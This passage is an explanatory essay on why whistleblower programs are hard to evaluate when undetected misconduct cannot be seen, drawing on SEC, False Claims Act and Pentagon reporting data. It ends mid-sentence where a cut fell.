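# Measuring Whether Whistleblower Programs Work When Undetected Misconduct Cannot Be Seen

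## What whistleblower programs do, and why their success is hard to count

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing in an organization to someone with the power to act on it. Whistleblower programs are the laws and offices governments use to encourage such reports, by protecting or paying the people who make them. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019) traced reward schemes back at least to the Middle Ages, but described the United States as the only country to have experimented with them extensively in recent decades. Two years later, *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) listed programs in sixteen other places.

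Agencies usually judge these programs by the number of tips they receive and by the headline recovery figure, the total of settlements, judgments or sanctions that an agency announces for a year. Neither number measures how much misconduct occurs. A program that deterred every firm from misconduct would receive no tips and recover nothing.

### Protection, payment and private lawsuits

The most basic kind of program forbids employers to punish a person who speaks up. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does much of this work. It enforces bans on retaliation under more than 20 federal laws, according to its *Whistleblower Protection* page. To establish retaliation, OSHA investigators must find that the employee did something the law protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then took action against the employee, and that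 the protected act motivated or contributed to that action. Courts struggle to establish this last connection, as Spagnolo and Nyreröd point out, because employers often answer that the whistleblower was a poor or disgruntled worker.

Other programs pay for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, runs the best-known one under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if their original information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the information for them. The agency decides whether to pursue the case.

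The False Claims Act, which President Lincoln signed in 1863 to curb fraud by suppliers to the Union Army, goes further and lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf for a share of what the government gets back. This is known as a qui tam suit. The complaint stays under seal, hidden from the public and the defendant, for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take the case over. If it does, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If it declines, the whistleblower may carry on alone for 25 to 30 percent. The Act also protects employees who suffer retaliation by entitling them to reinstatement and double back pay.

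### Detection and deterrence

All of these programs can help in two ways. The detection effect is the extra misconduct that comes to light because a program exists. The deterrence effect is the misconduct that does not happen because people expect someone to report them.

In the usual account of deterrence, which Nyreröd and Spagnolo adopt, whistleblower programs deter fraud by raising its expected cost. Suppose a supplier can gain $1 million by overbilling and will pay $8 million if caught. If the chance of getting caught rises from 10 to 20 percent, the expected penalty rises from $800,000 to $1.6 million, and the fraud is no longer profitable on average. The accounting researchers Berger and Lee add that programs can also influence managers who have done nothing wrong. These managers do not know about every fraud in their firm, but some of their employees might. Fear of a report to the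 SEC gives the managers reason to tighten internal controls and correct a fraud before a whistleblower reports it. A fraud that ends this way may never appear in any statistics.

In *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lee distinguishes how the threat of a report affects firms in general from what happens at one firm after an actual allegation. Evidence of the second kind is easier to find. Wilde (2017), reviewed by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, found fewer accounting irregularities at accused firms for at least two years after the allegation. That is encouraging, but a program's larger promise is to deter misconduct at firms that nobody has accused.

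### One count, two unknowns

In the first ten years of the SEC program the agency received more than 52,000 tips and collected almost $5 billion in sanctions, by the figures that Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, took from Berger and Lee's research. The two researchers warn there that "studying detected fraud does not tell us how much undetected fraud is occurring". The reason is a simple identity:

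reported cases = violations committed × probability that a violation is reported

or R = V × p. An agency sees R. It does not see V or p, and any value of R fits endless pairs of them. One hundred reports could come from 1,000 violations with a 10 percent chance of a report each, or from 10,000 with a 1 percent chance.

Suppose there are 1,000 violations a year and people report 10 percent of them, so the agency receives 100 reports. A whistleblower program then cuts violations to 500 and raises the share reported to 20 percent. The agency still receives 100 reports. If the program instead cut violations to 400, with the same 20 percent reported, the agency would receive 80 reports. Reports would have fallen by 20 percent, while misconduct fell by 60 percent.

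| Situation | Violations | Chance of a report | Reports | Violations nobody reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Program works, violations halve | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Program works, violations fall further | 400 | 20% | 80 | 320 |
| No program, misconduct grows | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 1,350 |

In the table's second row, the two effects cancel exactly. There are 500 fewer violations, 10 percent of which would have been reported, so reports fall by 50. The reporting rate for the remaining 500 violations rises by 10 percentage points, which adds 50 reports. The last row should worry an agency because reports rise by half, which looks like successful outreach, when the only change is an increase in wrongdoing.

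The identity simplifies by assuming that every report is true and that each violation is reported at most once. The chance of a report also differs from the detection rate, the probability that misconduct is caught, because auditors and police catch some misconduct without a tip and agencies fail to follow up some good tips.

Whistleblower programs can also get too much credit, because counterfactual detection (what would have been found, and when, had no whistleblower come forward) is rarely zero. The SEC can pay for information that significantly contributes to an investigation already under way, so some of the sanctions it links to whistleblowers come from cases its staff had already opened. Spagnolo and Nyreröd address this with a rough calculation. They divide the money linked to whistleblowers by all the claims received, which gives $60,498 per claim at the SEC, and compare it with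 about $2,263 per claim in salaries at the agency's whistleblower office. They argue that the program covers its administrative costs even if 90 percent of the money would have come in anyway. That would leave about $6,050 per claim, still more than the salaries. But the 90 percent is a deliberately harsh assumption, and the costs leave out the investigators and lawyers elsewhere in the agency who turn a tip into a sanction.

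### A flat count in practice

The US military's system for reporting sexual assault is a real example of the flat count. It serves victims rather than whistleblowers, but the number of reports still depends on how many people are affected and what share of them report, and the Pentagon tries to measure both. Every two years it confidentially surveys troops about unwanted sexual contact. About 36,000 indicated that they had experienced it in 2021 and about 29,000 in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while the estimated share who reported to the authorities rose from 20 to 25 percent. The 2021 estimates imply about 7,200 reports, and Stars and Stripes (2024) gave the number of active-duty reports in 2023 as 7,266. The count hardly changed while the estimated number of people affected fell by a fifth. The wider total, which includes more than active-duty troops, fell from 8,924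 reports in fiscal 2022 to 8,515 in fiscal 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *FY23 Annual Report Fact Sheet* (2024). On its own, that drop would be consistent with either fewer assaults or greater fear of reporting them.

The department's latest figures look better still. MyChesCo's *Military Assault Estimates Fall, but Most Cases Go Unreported* reports an estimated 20,492 people affected in fiscal 2025, down from 29,061 two years earlier, and WOKV's *More troops are reporting unwanted sexual contact, but numbers still fall* puts the reporting rate at 33 percent. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2024) explains that officials calculate the reporting rate from the survey's estimate of prevalence and a database of official reports. In the identity's terms, p is R divided by V. If fewer victims were willing to disclose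 an assault even on a confidential survey, V would be too low and p too high, and the figures would look the same as if assaults had fallen and reporting had risen.

Protect Our Defenders' *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group for survivors, raises a similar concern that fear of reporting, rather than a fall in assaults, may be driving the numbers. The department, now called the Department of War, lists prevalence first among its two primary measures of progress in its *FY25 Annual Report*. An annex to that report contains a second measure of p, the reporting rate, based on asking survey respondents directly whether they reported. In 2025, 34 percent of affected women and 16 percent of affected men said they had, which the department describes as unchanged from 2023. The two measures of p are hard to reconcile. A third of the estimated 20,492 people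 affected is roughly 6,800 reports, only about 7 percent fewer than in 2023, whereas a constant reporting rate and the survey's lower prevalence would imply a fall of nearly 30 percent. If the 2023 rate of 25 percent still held, 6,800 reports would imply some 27,000 people affected. Sampling error or differences in what the two sources count could explain the gap. The fall in prevalence may well be real, but its estimated size depends on how candid the respondents were.

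Every method for estimating hidden misconduct relies on at least one identifying assumption, a claim that analysts need to turn observed data into an estimate but that nobody can fully test. One example is the assumption that troops answered as candidly in 2025 as in 2023.

### Selection, and ways around it

Such assumptions are needed because of selection, the process that makes visible cases differ from the cases nobody sees. The SEC pays only where sanctions exceed $1 million, so the cases that earn awards are large. A fraud that forty clerks process is more likely to surface than one known only to two partners. Selection can also make a program look good. Call and colleagues (2018) found that enforcement actions involving whistleblowers were associated with higher penalties and longer jail terms. Spagnolo and Nyreröd, who review the study, take this as a sign that whistleblowers bring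 valuable information. They may be right, but a reward that is a percentage of the penalty also draws whistleblowers toward big cases, and the correlation would appear even if their information added little.

A before-and-after comparison is not enough either, since misconduct might have risen or fallen without the program. Berger and Lee observe that it is hard to find a comparison group of unaffected firms, because the Dodd-Frank reward provision covered all public US firms at almost the same time. Researchers have looked for other ways to isolate the program's effect.

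One way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected is to study an event that makes people look much harder at some firms for reasons unrelated to those firms' honesty. Suppose fraud comes to light at 4 in every 100 firms in ordinary times and at 10 in every 100 comparable firms under closer scrutiny. Ordinary scrutiny then catches at most 40 percent of frauds, and less if the closer scrutiny also misses some. The estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are caught relies on one such event, the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen.

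Random audits avoid selection bias in which cases are examined. If a tax agency randomly picks 1,000 returns out of a million and finds errors in 80, it can estimate that auditors would find errors in about 80,000 of the million. The estimate leaves out errors that auditors overlook.

The pattern of discoveries over time can help show whether a program works when misconduct lasts for years, as with cartels, in which competitors secretly fix prices. When a new program makes discovery more likely, discoveries should jump as enforcers work through the cartels already running. If firms keep forming cartels at the old pace, discoveries should then settle no lower than before. If discoveries fall below the old level while the program stays in force, fewer cartels are probably forming. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested a policy of leniency for early confessors by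 applying a formal model of cartel behavior to 20 years of US charging documents. The results were consistent with gains in both detection and deterrence.

Complete transaction records allow a different approach, because they include dishonest transactions along with honest ones. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, records the bills it pays whether or not anyone suspects fraud. Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe how the economist Jetson Leder-Luis compared spending on types of care that whistleblower lawsuits had exposed with spending on similar types that the lawsuits had not touched. The gap that opens after a lawsuit is an estimate of the billing that stopped. The researcher does not need to know p, but must assume that the two kinds of spending would have moved together without the lawsuit, and that the billing that stopped was mostly fraudulent.

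Anonymous surveys of potential whistleblowers can measure the reporting probability directly. In 1983, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, 69 percent of federal employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, and the most common reason they gave was that nothing would be done. Surveys can also track misconduct itself. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, compared surveys from 1992 and 2010 in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) and found that fewer employees perceived any wrongdoing in 2010. According to Federal Times' *Blowing the whistle* (2011), the share with direct knowledge of wrongdoing fell by more than a third from 17.7 percent in 1992, while more of those who spoke up said they had faced at least a threat of reprisal. But employees can only describe what they notice, so the same decline would have appeared if wrongdoers had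 learned to hide misconduct better.

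## The False Claims Act's record year: what $6.8 billion does and does not show

The US Justice Department, which enforces the False Claims Act, publishes the amount recovered under it each year. The largest annual total so far is more than $6.8 billion, for fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. According to the department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, more than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, and total recoveries since 1986, when Congress strengthened the Act, passed $85 billion.

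These figures answer a narrow question about how much defendants agreed or were under orders to pay.

### What the total includes

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* break the year down as follows.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All settlements and judgments | $6,888 million |
| Cases that began without a qui tam suit | $1,548 million |
| Qui tam suits that the government took over or otherwise pursued | $3,052 million |
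| Qui tam suits that the government declined | $2,288 million |
| Shares awarded to whistleblowers | $330 million |

The statistics include settlements, which are promises to pay, and judgments, which are orders to pay, so a case can be counted before any money changes hands. The law firm Covington calculated that six cases made up nearly 60 percent of the 2025 total, and that three of the six were judgments, together worth more than $2.8 billion, that the defendants had appealed. Without those three, the total is about $4.1 billion, which would still be the fifth-highest since 1986.

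The largest judgment, about $1.64 billion, is against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, over its promotion of two HIV drugs. *Key Details As 3rd Circ. Ponders FCA's Fate, $1.6B J&J Fine* (Overley, 2026) dates the original lawsuit to December 2012, and *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal* (ArentFox Schiff) dates the conduct to between 2006 and 2014. The 2025 total therefore has little to do with how much fraud companies committed that year.

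The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, heard oral argument in Janssen's appeal on March 18, 2026. The company argues that nobody showed its alleged falsehoods mattered to the government's decision to pay. The court must also consider whether the Constitution allows private people to bring these suits. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* describes one judge as possibly more open to a narrower objection to suits the government has declined to join, which include the one against Janssen.

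The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected one constitutional challenge to qui tam suits on September 1, 2026. It left two others for the lower court to consider, according to the National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*. The Third Circuit had not yet ruled when Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* discussed that decision. If Janssen wins on constitutional grounds, the government will be unable to collect $1.64 billion, but the amount of fraud will not have changed.

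### Losses, multiples and penalties

Even a judgment that the defendant pays in full is a poor measure of the government's loss, because the Act makes a defendant liable for three times the damage plus a penalty for each false claim. In the Janssen case, the judge ordered $360 million in tripled damages and $1.28 billion in penalties on nearly 160,000 claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The damages imply a loss of $120 million, and the whole judgment is nearly 14 times that amount.

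A False Claims Act penalty doesn't require a financial loss. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* (2025) reports that CVS is contesting a $165 million penalty in a case where the jury found no damages.

Other cases settle for much lower multiples, because the department gives credit to companies that disclose their own misconduct or cooperate. Estimating losses from the $6.8 billion total would require the multiple for every case, since dividing by three would overstate some losses and understate others. The health care figure also covers only federal losses, so it leaves out the money that many of the same cases recovered for state Medicaid programs.

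The timing of large settlements also affects the annual figure. According to Covington, two of the six biggest cases settled within about two weeks after fiscal 2024 ended. If the parties had signed in September 2024 instead of October, the money would have counted toward the previous year. Comparisons over longer periods are also flawed because, until October 2019, the department's figures for cases without a whistleblower left out matters that local US Attorneys' offices handled separately. Some of the growth since then is due to better record-keeping.

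The count of 1,297 new suits needs the same caution. Almost none of them can have contributed to the year's recoveries, since cases often take years. Only 458 concerned health care and 41 concerned defense. In *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis puts the remaining category at 798, more than 200 above the year before, and notes that the department had publicly encouraged suits about cybersecurity, tariffs and diversity programs. The firm suspects that many of the other suits in that category still concern pandemic loans to small businesses.

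Not every suit comes from an employee who decided to speak up. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, suggests that the Justice Department attributes the growth to AI-powered "data miners". They search public data for signs of fraud and need not have any connection to the companies they sue. A record number of suits could therefore mean more fraud, braver insiders or cheaper software. Suits still under seal, and those that courts later dismiss, complicate the count further.

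### From money ordered to money kept

Three amounts are easy to confuse: the money a court orders or a defendant promises, the money the government collects, and the money it keeps after paying the whistleblower. The Justice Department's statistics include the amount ordered or promised but have no column for the amount collected.

The whistleblowers' shares offer a rough check, because the department pays them out of what it collects. In 2025 they came to $330 million, or 6.2 percent of the $5.34 billion from qui tam suits. Since 1986 they have averaged 16.3 percent, which is within the legal range of 15 to 30 percent. TAF Coalition attributes the low 2025 figure to the judgments on appeal, and the arithmetic largely supports this explanation. If all three big judgments came from qui tam suits, removing them leaves about $2.5 billion, and the shares equal roughly 13 percent of that. Morgan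 Lewis suggests other possible causes, such as disputes over what a whistleblower is owed and settlements that resolve far more than the whistleblower alleged.

The gap is widest in the suits that the government declined. The shares of whistleblowers who pursued these suits without the government totaled $44 million in 2025. At the usual 25 to 30 percent, that implies collections of about $150 million to $180 million, against $2.29 billion in announced settlements and judgments. This is an inference, since the department may collect money in one year and settle the whistleblower's share in another. But it suggests that less than a tenth of the $2.29 billion had been collected and had a whistleblower's share paid from it.

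If Janssen loses its appeal and pays in full, the whistleblowers would receive 25 to 30 percent, or between $410 million and $490 million, and the government would keep around $1.2 billion. If the court upheld the damages but struck out the penalties, the government would keep no more than $270 million.

### A benchmark for what is lost

Judging whether $6.8 billion is a lot requires some idea of the losses to compare it with. TAF Coalition divides the qui tam total by all federal spending and gets 0.076 percent, but most federal spending isn't stolen, so the percentage is small mainly because the government spends so much.

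The usual benchmark is the government's estimate of improper payments, meaning payments that do not meet a program's rules. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, gives these estimates:

| Program | Share of payments | Improper payments |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 6.55% | $28.83 billion |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans) | 6.09% | $23.67 billion |
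| Medicare drug coverage | 4.00% | $4.23 billion |
| Medicaid | 6.12% | $37.39 billion |
| Children's Health Insurance Program | 7.05% | $1.37 billion |

Together they come to about $95.5 billion. Health care accounted for $5.7 billion of the False Claims Act total, equal to 6 percent of that $95.5 billion, or about 3 percent without the three judgments on appeal.

Neither percentage is a detection rate. CMS warns that its measurement "is not a measure of fraud". Most improper payments are counted as improper because missing paperwork kept a reviewer from telling whether they were proper. In Medicaid, insufficient documentation accounts for 77 percent of the estimate, or about $29 billion, and CMS says that this generally does not indicate fraud or abuse. The estimates also include underpayments and payments that would have been proper if a state or contractor had completed an administrative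 step.

The benchmark can therefore rise without any increase in dishonesty. Medicaid's rate rose from 5.09 to 6.12 percent in a year, which CMS attributes to the end of pandemic rules that had let states skip some checks on patients and providers. Traditional Medicare's rate fell to 6.55 percent in fiscal 2025, then rose to 7.32 percent, or $33.96 billion, in fiscal 2026, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). The fiscal 2026 estimate covers claims from July 2024 through June 2025, before many of the government's recent anti-fraud measures.

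The benchmark also misses a good deal of fraud. If a clinic invents a visit and forges a convincing record, the payment looks proper. In the Janssen case, the jury's verdict concerned how the company had promoted its drugs, and a reviewer who examined one patient's prescription would have had little chance of learning what a sales representative had told the doctor.

Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, identify three common kinds of fraud that differ in how easily paperwork would expose them. In upcoding, a provider gives the right care but bills for something more expensive. In substandard care, the provider bills for the right care but delivers something worse. In medical necessity fraud, the provider delivers exactly what it bills for, but the patient did not need it. Substandard care may leave very little for a reviewer to find because a nursing home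 that neglects its residents, for example, writes its own notes.

The two economists put US health care fraud, public and private, between $10 billion and $200 billion a year. They get this range by doubling the two government figures already discussed, over $5 billion in annual recoveries and over $100 billion in improper payments reported in 2023, because government pays for roughly half of health insurance. The lower end assumes that enforcement catches all fraud, which the economists consider unlikely. The upper end is a ceiling only if the fraud missing from the improper-payment estimate is smaller than the honest mistakes included in it. That is plausible because much of the estimate reflects missing paperwork, but nobody has shown it.

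Better data might be available if CMS tried to separate fraud from improper payments. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026) describes a GAO audit that found CMS's main process for ranking Medicare's weaknesses scores the likelihood of an improper payment rather than of fraud. CMS's fraud center could not tell the auditors how many of the weaknesses on its list involved fraud. The health department disagreed with GAO's recommendation to add full fraud risk assessments to that process.

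### How much the whistleblower added

Suppose we knew exactly how much cash each case had brought in. The whistleblower's contribution would still depend on counterfactual detection, which a simple formula takes into account:

added recovery = cash collected × (1 − chance the case would have been found anyway)

Suppose a supplier overbills the government by $10 million a year. After three years, when the loss has reached $30 million, an employee files a qui tam suit. The company settles for $60 million, twice the loss, and pays in full. If there was a 30 percent chance that auditors would have found the fraud and collected the same amount without the suit, the expected added recovery is $60 million × 0.7, or $42 million.

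The government still owes the whistleblower a share of the full $60 million, including the part it might have recovered by itself. At 20 percent, that share is $12 million, so the net gain is $30 million. The government gains money only if its chance of finding the case without the whistleblower is below 100 percent minus the whistleblower's share. With a 20 percent share, that chance must be below 80 percent, before counting the cost of lawyers and investigators.

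The suit also saved money by stopping the fraud sooner. If the auditors would have found the fraud two years after the employee did, the suit saved $20 million. If they would never have found it, and the overbilling would have gone on for five more years until the contract ended, the suit saved $50 million. Weighted by the chance of each, the expected saving is 0.3 × $20 million + 0.7 × $50 million, or $41 million. The headline figure includes none of this, though Leder-Luis's work on Medicare billing tries to measure savings of this kind.

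The headline figure can be larger when fraud is caught later, even though the government has lost more. If the fraud had run for five years, the loss would have been $50 million, and a settlement at the same multiple would have brought in $100 million rather than $60 million. The formula above therefore slightly overstates the benefit, because it assumes that a later audit would have collected the same amount. With a 30 percent chance of collecting $100 million, the government could have expected $30 million without the whistleblower, so the added recovery is $30 million rather than $42 million. Subtracting the whistleblower's $12 million and adding the $41 million in prevented losses gives a total benefit of $59 million.

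Nobody observes the 30 percent. Analysts could look for signs of it, such as an audit already under way when the suit arrived, or another informant who came forward soon after. They would also have to weight each case's chance of discovery by the money recovered. Suppose one case brings in $90 million and had an 80 percent chance of discovery without the whistleblower, while another brings in $10 million and had a 10 percent chance. The added recovery is $18 million plus $9 million, or $27 million. Using the simple average of the two chances, 45 percent, would give $55 million, about twice the right answer. Since six cases made up most of the 2025 total, any serious estimate for that year depends mainly on what would have happened in those six without a whistleblower.

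The declined suits produced 43 percent of the qui tam total. The government learned of the allegations in these suits and still chose not to litigate, so it seems unlikely that it would have collected the money if it had found the same facts by itself. If so, the added recovery is close to the full amount. But the government may also decline a suit because it trusts the whistleblower's lawyers to do the work, and in that case it might well have acted if nobody else had been available.

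Other errors understate the whistleblower program's effect. If a company confesses before anyone has filed a suit, the department records the case as its own. But the company may have confessed because it feared that an employee was about to sue, in which case the whistleblower program deserves credit for money that the statistics attribute to the department.

### Twenty dollars for every dollar spent

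Supporters of the Act often express its value as a return on investment. TAF Coalition's *False Claims Act Enforcement* claims that the government gets back $20 for every $1 it spends. The number comes from a 2013 study of Medicare and Medicaid cases by Jack A. Mayer, commissioned by the group's affiliate, the Taxpayers Against Fraud Education Fund. Mayer found that from fiscal 2008 through 2012 the government spent $574.6 million on prosecuting health care fraud and recovered $9.38 billion, a ratio of 16.33 to 1. Adding criminal fines and the financial penalties paid to states raised the ratio to about 20 to 1.

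TAF Coalition says the $574.6 million covers both the government's lawyers and the whistleblowers' shares. That is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's own table, which puts whistleblowers' shares in health cases alone at $1.48 billion for those five years. If the shares were an extra cost, the government would have spent about $2.05 billion to recover $9.38 billion, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. But Mayer may have already subtracted the shares from the recoveries. The department's health settlements and judgments for the period total $10.97 billion, or $9.49 billion after the shares, which is close to his $9.38 billion. In that case, the 16 to 1 ratio holds and only the group's description of it is wrong.

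A bigger problem is that the ratio measures the return on enforcement spending only if none of the money would have come in without that spending. If half would have come in anyway, 16 to 1 becomes 8 to 1. Under Spagnolo and Nyreröd's harsh assumption for the SEC, that 90 percent would have come in anyway, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and the program still pays for itself. But the costs exclude what whistleblowers' lawyers, the courts and defendants spend, and the years don't match, since much of the money collected in 2008 came from work in earlier years.

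TAF Coalition argues that the true return must be higher than 20 to 1 because the ratio leaves out deterrence. That is a fair point, but a program that deterred more fraud would have less to recover, so its ratio could fall.

Even if the 20 to 1 figure is exactly right, it is an average, and Congress needs to know how much the next dollar of funding would recover. For example, an office of ten lawyers who cost $1 million each and recover $200 million in total has an average return of 20 to 1. If two of them brought in $180 million from the two biggest cases, the other eight recovered an average of $2.5 million each. An eleventh lawyer would start with the best case the first ten had passed over, and might recover less than $2.5 million. But if the office is so overworked that strong cases sit untouched, the eleventh lawyer could recover much more.

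The 2025 figures suggest that the average recovery could be a misleading guide to what one more suit would bring in. The six largest cases brought in nearly $700 million each on paper. The department's pandemic fraud cases produced more than $230 million from more than 200 settlements and judgments, or about $1 million each. If Morgan Lewis is right that many of the new suits concern pandemic loans, a further rise in filings would add more of these smaller cases. Each would also take time from the government lawyers who must read it and decide whether to join.

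To estimate the return on one more dollar of spending, researchers would need a change in spending unrelated to the supply of good cases. For example, if Congress gave some US Attorneys' offices extra fraud lawyers by lottery, researchers could compare what those offices and the others collected over the following years. Even then, they would have to subtract money from cases that the new lawyers had taken from colleagues elsewhere.

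## Sealed lawsuits and confidential tips: which reports the public ever sees

Every whistleblower case in an agency's annual total began with a person who noticed something wrong. Many such concerns never become public cases because a manager fixes the problem, the employee keeps quiet, the agency sets the tip aside, or a court dismisses the suit. Each of these filters adds its own selection bias.

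### Concerns that never leave the company

Suppose a clerk notices that her firm is booking next quarter's sales early. She tells the finance director, who corrects the accounts. The misconduct stops, and no agency hears of it. If the director had told her to drop it, she might have gone to the SEC. Public cases therefore come disproportionately from companies that handle complaints badly. If every company got better at handling complaints, tips to agencies would fall, which would look just like a loss of trust in the agencies.

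The public sometimes learns of internal reports. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a whistleblower who received more than $37 million after persistent internal complaints led the employer to investigate and then report itself.

The law can also lead employees to report outside their company rather than inside it. In Digital Realty (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. According to the SEC (2018), tips rose in the months after the ruling and passed 5,200 for the year. Some of the additional tips may have been concerns that employees would otherwise have raised only with their employer.

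An employee may also decide to tell nobody. Workers who want to alert an agency risk reprisals and may worry about what their non-disclosure agreements allow, according to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought 11 enforcement actions over attempts to keep people from talking to it. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that kept hundreds of clients from volunteering information to the agency. The investment adviser GQG Partners paid $500,000, partly over an agreement that required a former employee to withdraw any earlier statements that might support an investigation.

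Employees also have to trust the agency itself. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes an enforcement lawyer who, over four years, sent more than 500 emails containing confidential information, including whistleblowers' identities, to and from a personal account. The people who still come forward are probably those with the least to lose, such as former staff. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent misconduct known only to people who cannot risk losing their jobs.

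### Tips the SEC sets aside

Lawyers, accountants and market specialists in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence sort incoming tips. Some lead to an investigation or an examination. The public cannot tell whether the others were false, too vague to pursue, or true and overlooked.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) describe a man who tried for nine years to alert the SEC to Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme. He handed over everything he knew in May 2000 and reported his concerns five times. The public knows that the SEC was wrong to ignore him because the scheme later collapsed. If a fraud never collapses, a true tip about it looks the same in the files as a false one.

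Staff with limited time probably favor tips that are specific, well documented and easy to check, so enforcement cases will tend to involve the frauds that are easiest to prove. An auditor could test this by investigating a random sample of rejected tips. The SEC Office of Inspector General listed no audit of tip handling among those completed or under way in the six months to September 2025.

Even the number of tips requires careful interpretation. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. Both had also submitted many tips in earlier years.

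| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

In 2024 the total rose by 36 percent, while tips from everyone else fell slightly. In 2025 the total rose by only 8 percent, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. Anyone who judged the program by the total would have overestimated the growth in tips from everyone else in 2024 and underestimated it in 2025.

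### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 enforcement actions. Hardly any of them can have sent their tips that year, so the ratio of 48 recipients to the year's 27,000 tips, about one in 560, is not the rate at which tips succeed.

Before a whistleblower can apply for an award, the tip must lead to or aid an investigation that ends in an action with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC then posts a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply. Staff gather evidence about what the whistleblower contributed and issue a preliminary decision, which the whistleblower may contest before the final order. The process can take years.

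The delay matters because the number of tips has grown. Suppose that exactly 1 percent of tips earn an award, always seven years later. If the SEC received 5,000 tips seven years ago and 25,000 this year, it will make 50 awards this year. Dividing this year's awards by this year's tips gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of the true rate. To calculate the true rate, the SEC would have to follow all the tips from one year until it had closed every resulting case.

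The number of awards includes each member of a group that reported together, and someone granted awards in two separate orders is counted twice. It leaves out anyone who never applied.

Award totals are even less informative. They fell from over $255 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $60 million in fiscal 2025, though the number of recipients rose from 47 to 48. Two whistleblowers shared about $98 million of the 2024 total. The SEC paid out about $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded, because it was paying awards from previous years. One whistleblower won an award in 2025 but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money in the case.

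The SEC also refused awards to 275 people in 2025. Together with the 48 recipients, that suggests about 15 percent of claimants succeeded. This rate is also a weak measure of the quality of tips, because anyone who sees a posted notice can apply. The agency turns down people whose information its investigators never received or never used, and it barred five claimants that year over frivolous claims.

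### What the SEC no longer publishes

The fiscal 2024 report included several figures that the 2025 edition left out, such as the number of award applications (396) and the share of recipients who were company insiders (62 percent). Most usefully, it separated the 27 recipients who had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination from the 20 who had contributed to one already open.

That split was the closest the report came to evidence about what the SEC would have detected without the tips, though it was only a rough guide. The SEC might have found some of the 27 cases later by itself, and in some of the 20, another whistleblower might have prompted the investigation. IADC (2018), an association of defense lawyers, reported that the SEC's whistleblower office was then tracking over 700 matters in which a tip had caused the agency to open an inquiry or investigation. That number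 includes tips that led to SEC action but had not earned an award, and the 2025 edition has no equivalent.

Before the SEC publishes an award order, it typically blacks out the award percentage, the name of the enforcement action and other details that could identify the whistleblower. This policy is sensible, since fewer people would come forward without it, but it prevents outsiders from matching awards to cases. As a result, they can't check whether whistleblowers' cases were larger than others, or how much of the evidence the whistleblower supplied.

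Dayton (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of SEC Enforcement Actions*, had to guess which actions involved whistleblowers. She treated cases about corporate reporting, market manipulation and securities offerings as likely, because more people tend to know about such violations. These cases became more common after the SEC opened its whistleblower office in 2011, and their median sanctions fell relative to those in other cases. She suggested this may be because tips help the SEC find small violations it would otherwise miss. But she warned that she had too little data for a robust statistical test, and that other changes in enforcement could explain the pattern.

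### Suits under seal and suits dismissed

Qui tam suits face a different set of filters, starting with a lawyer. Courts do not let these whistleblowers represent themselves, so both the whistleblower and the lawyer must think the case worthwhile. In the model that Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, uses, they file if

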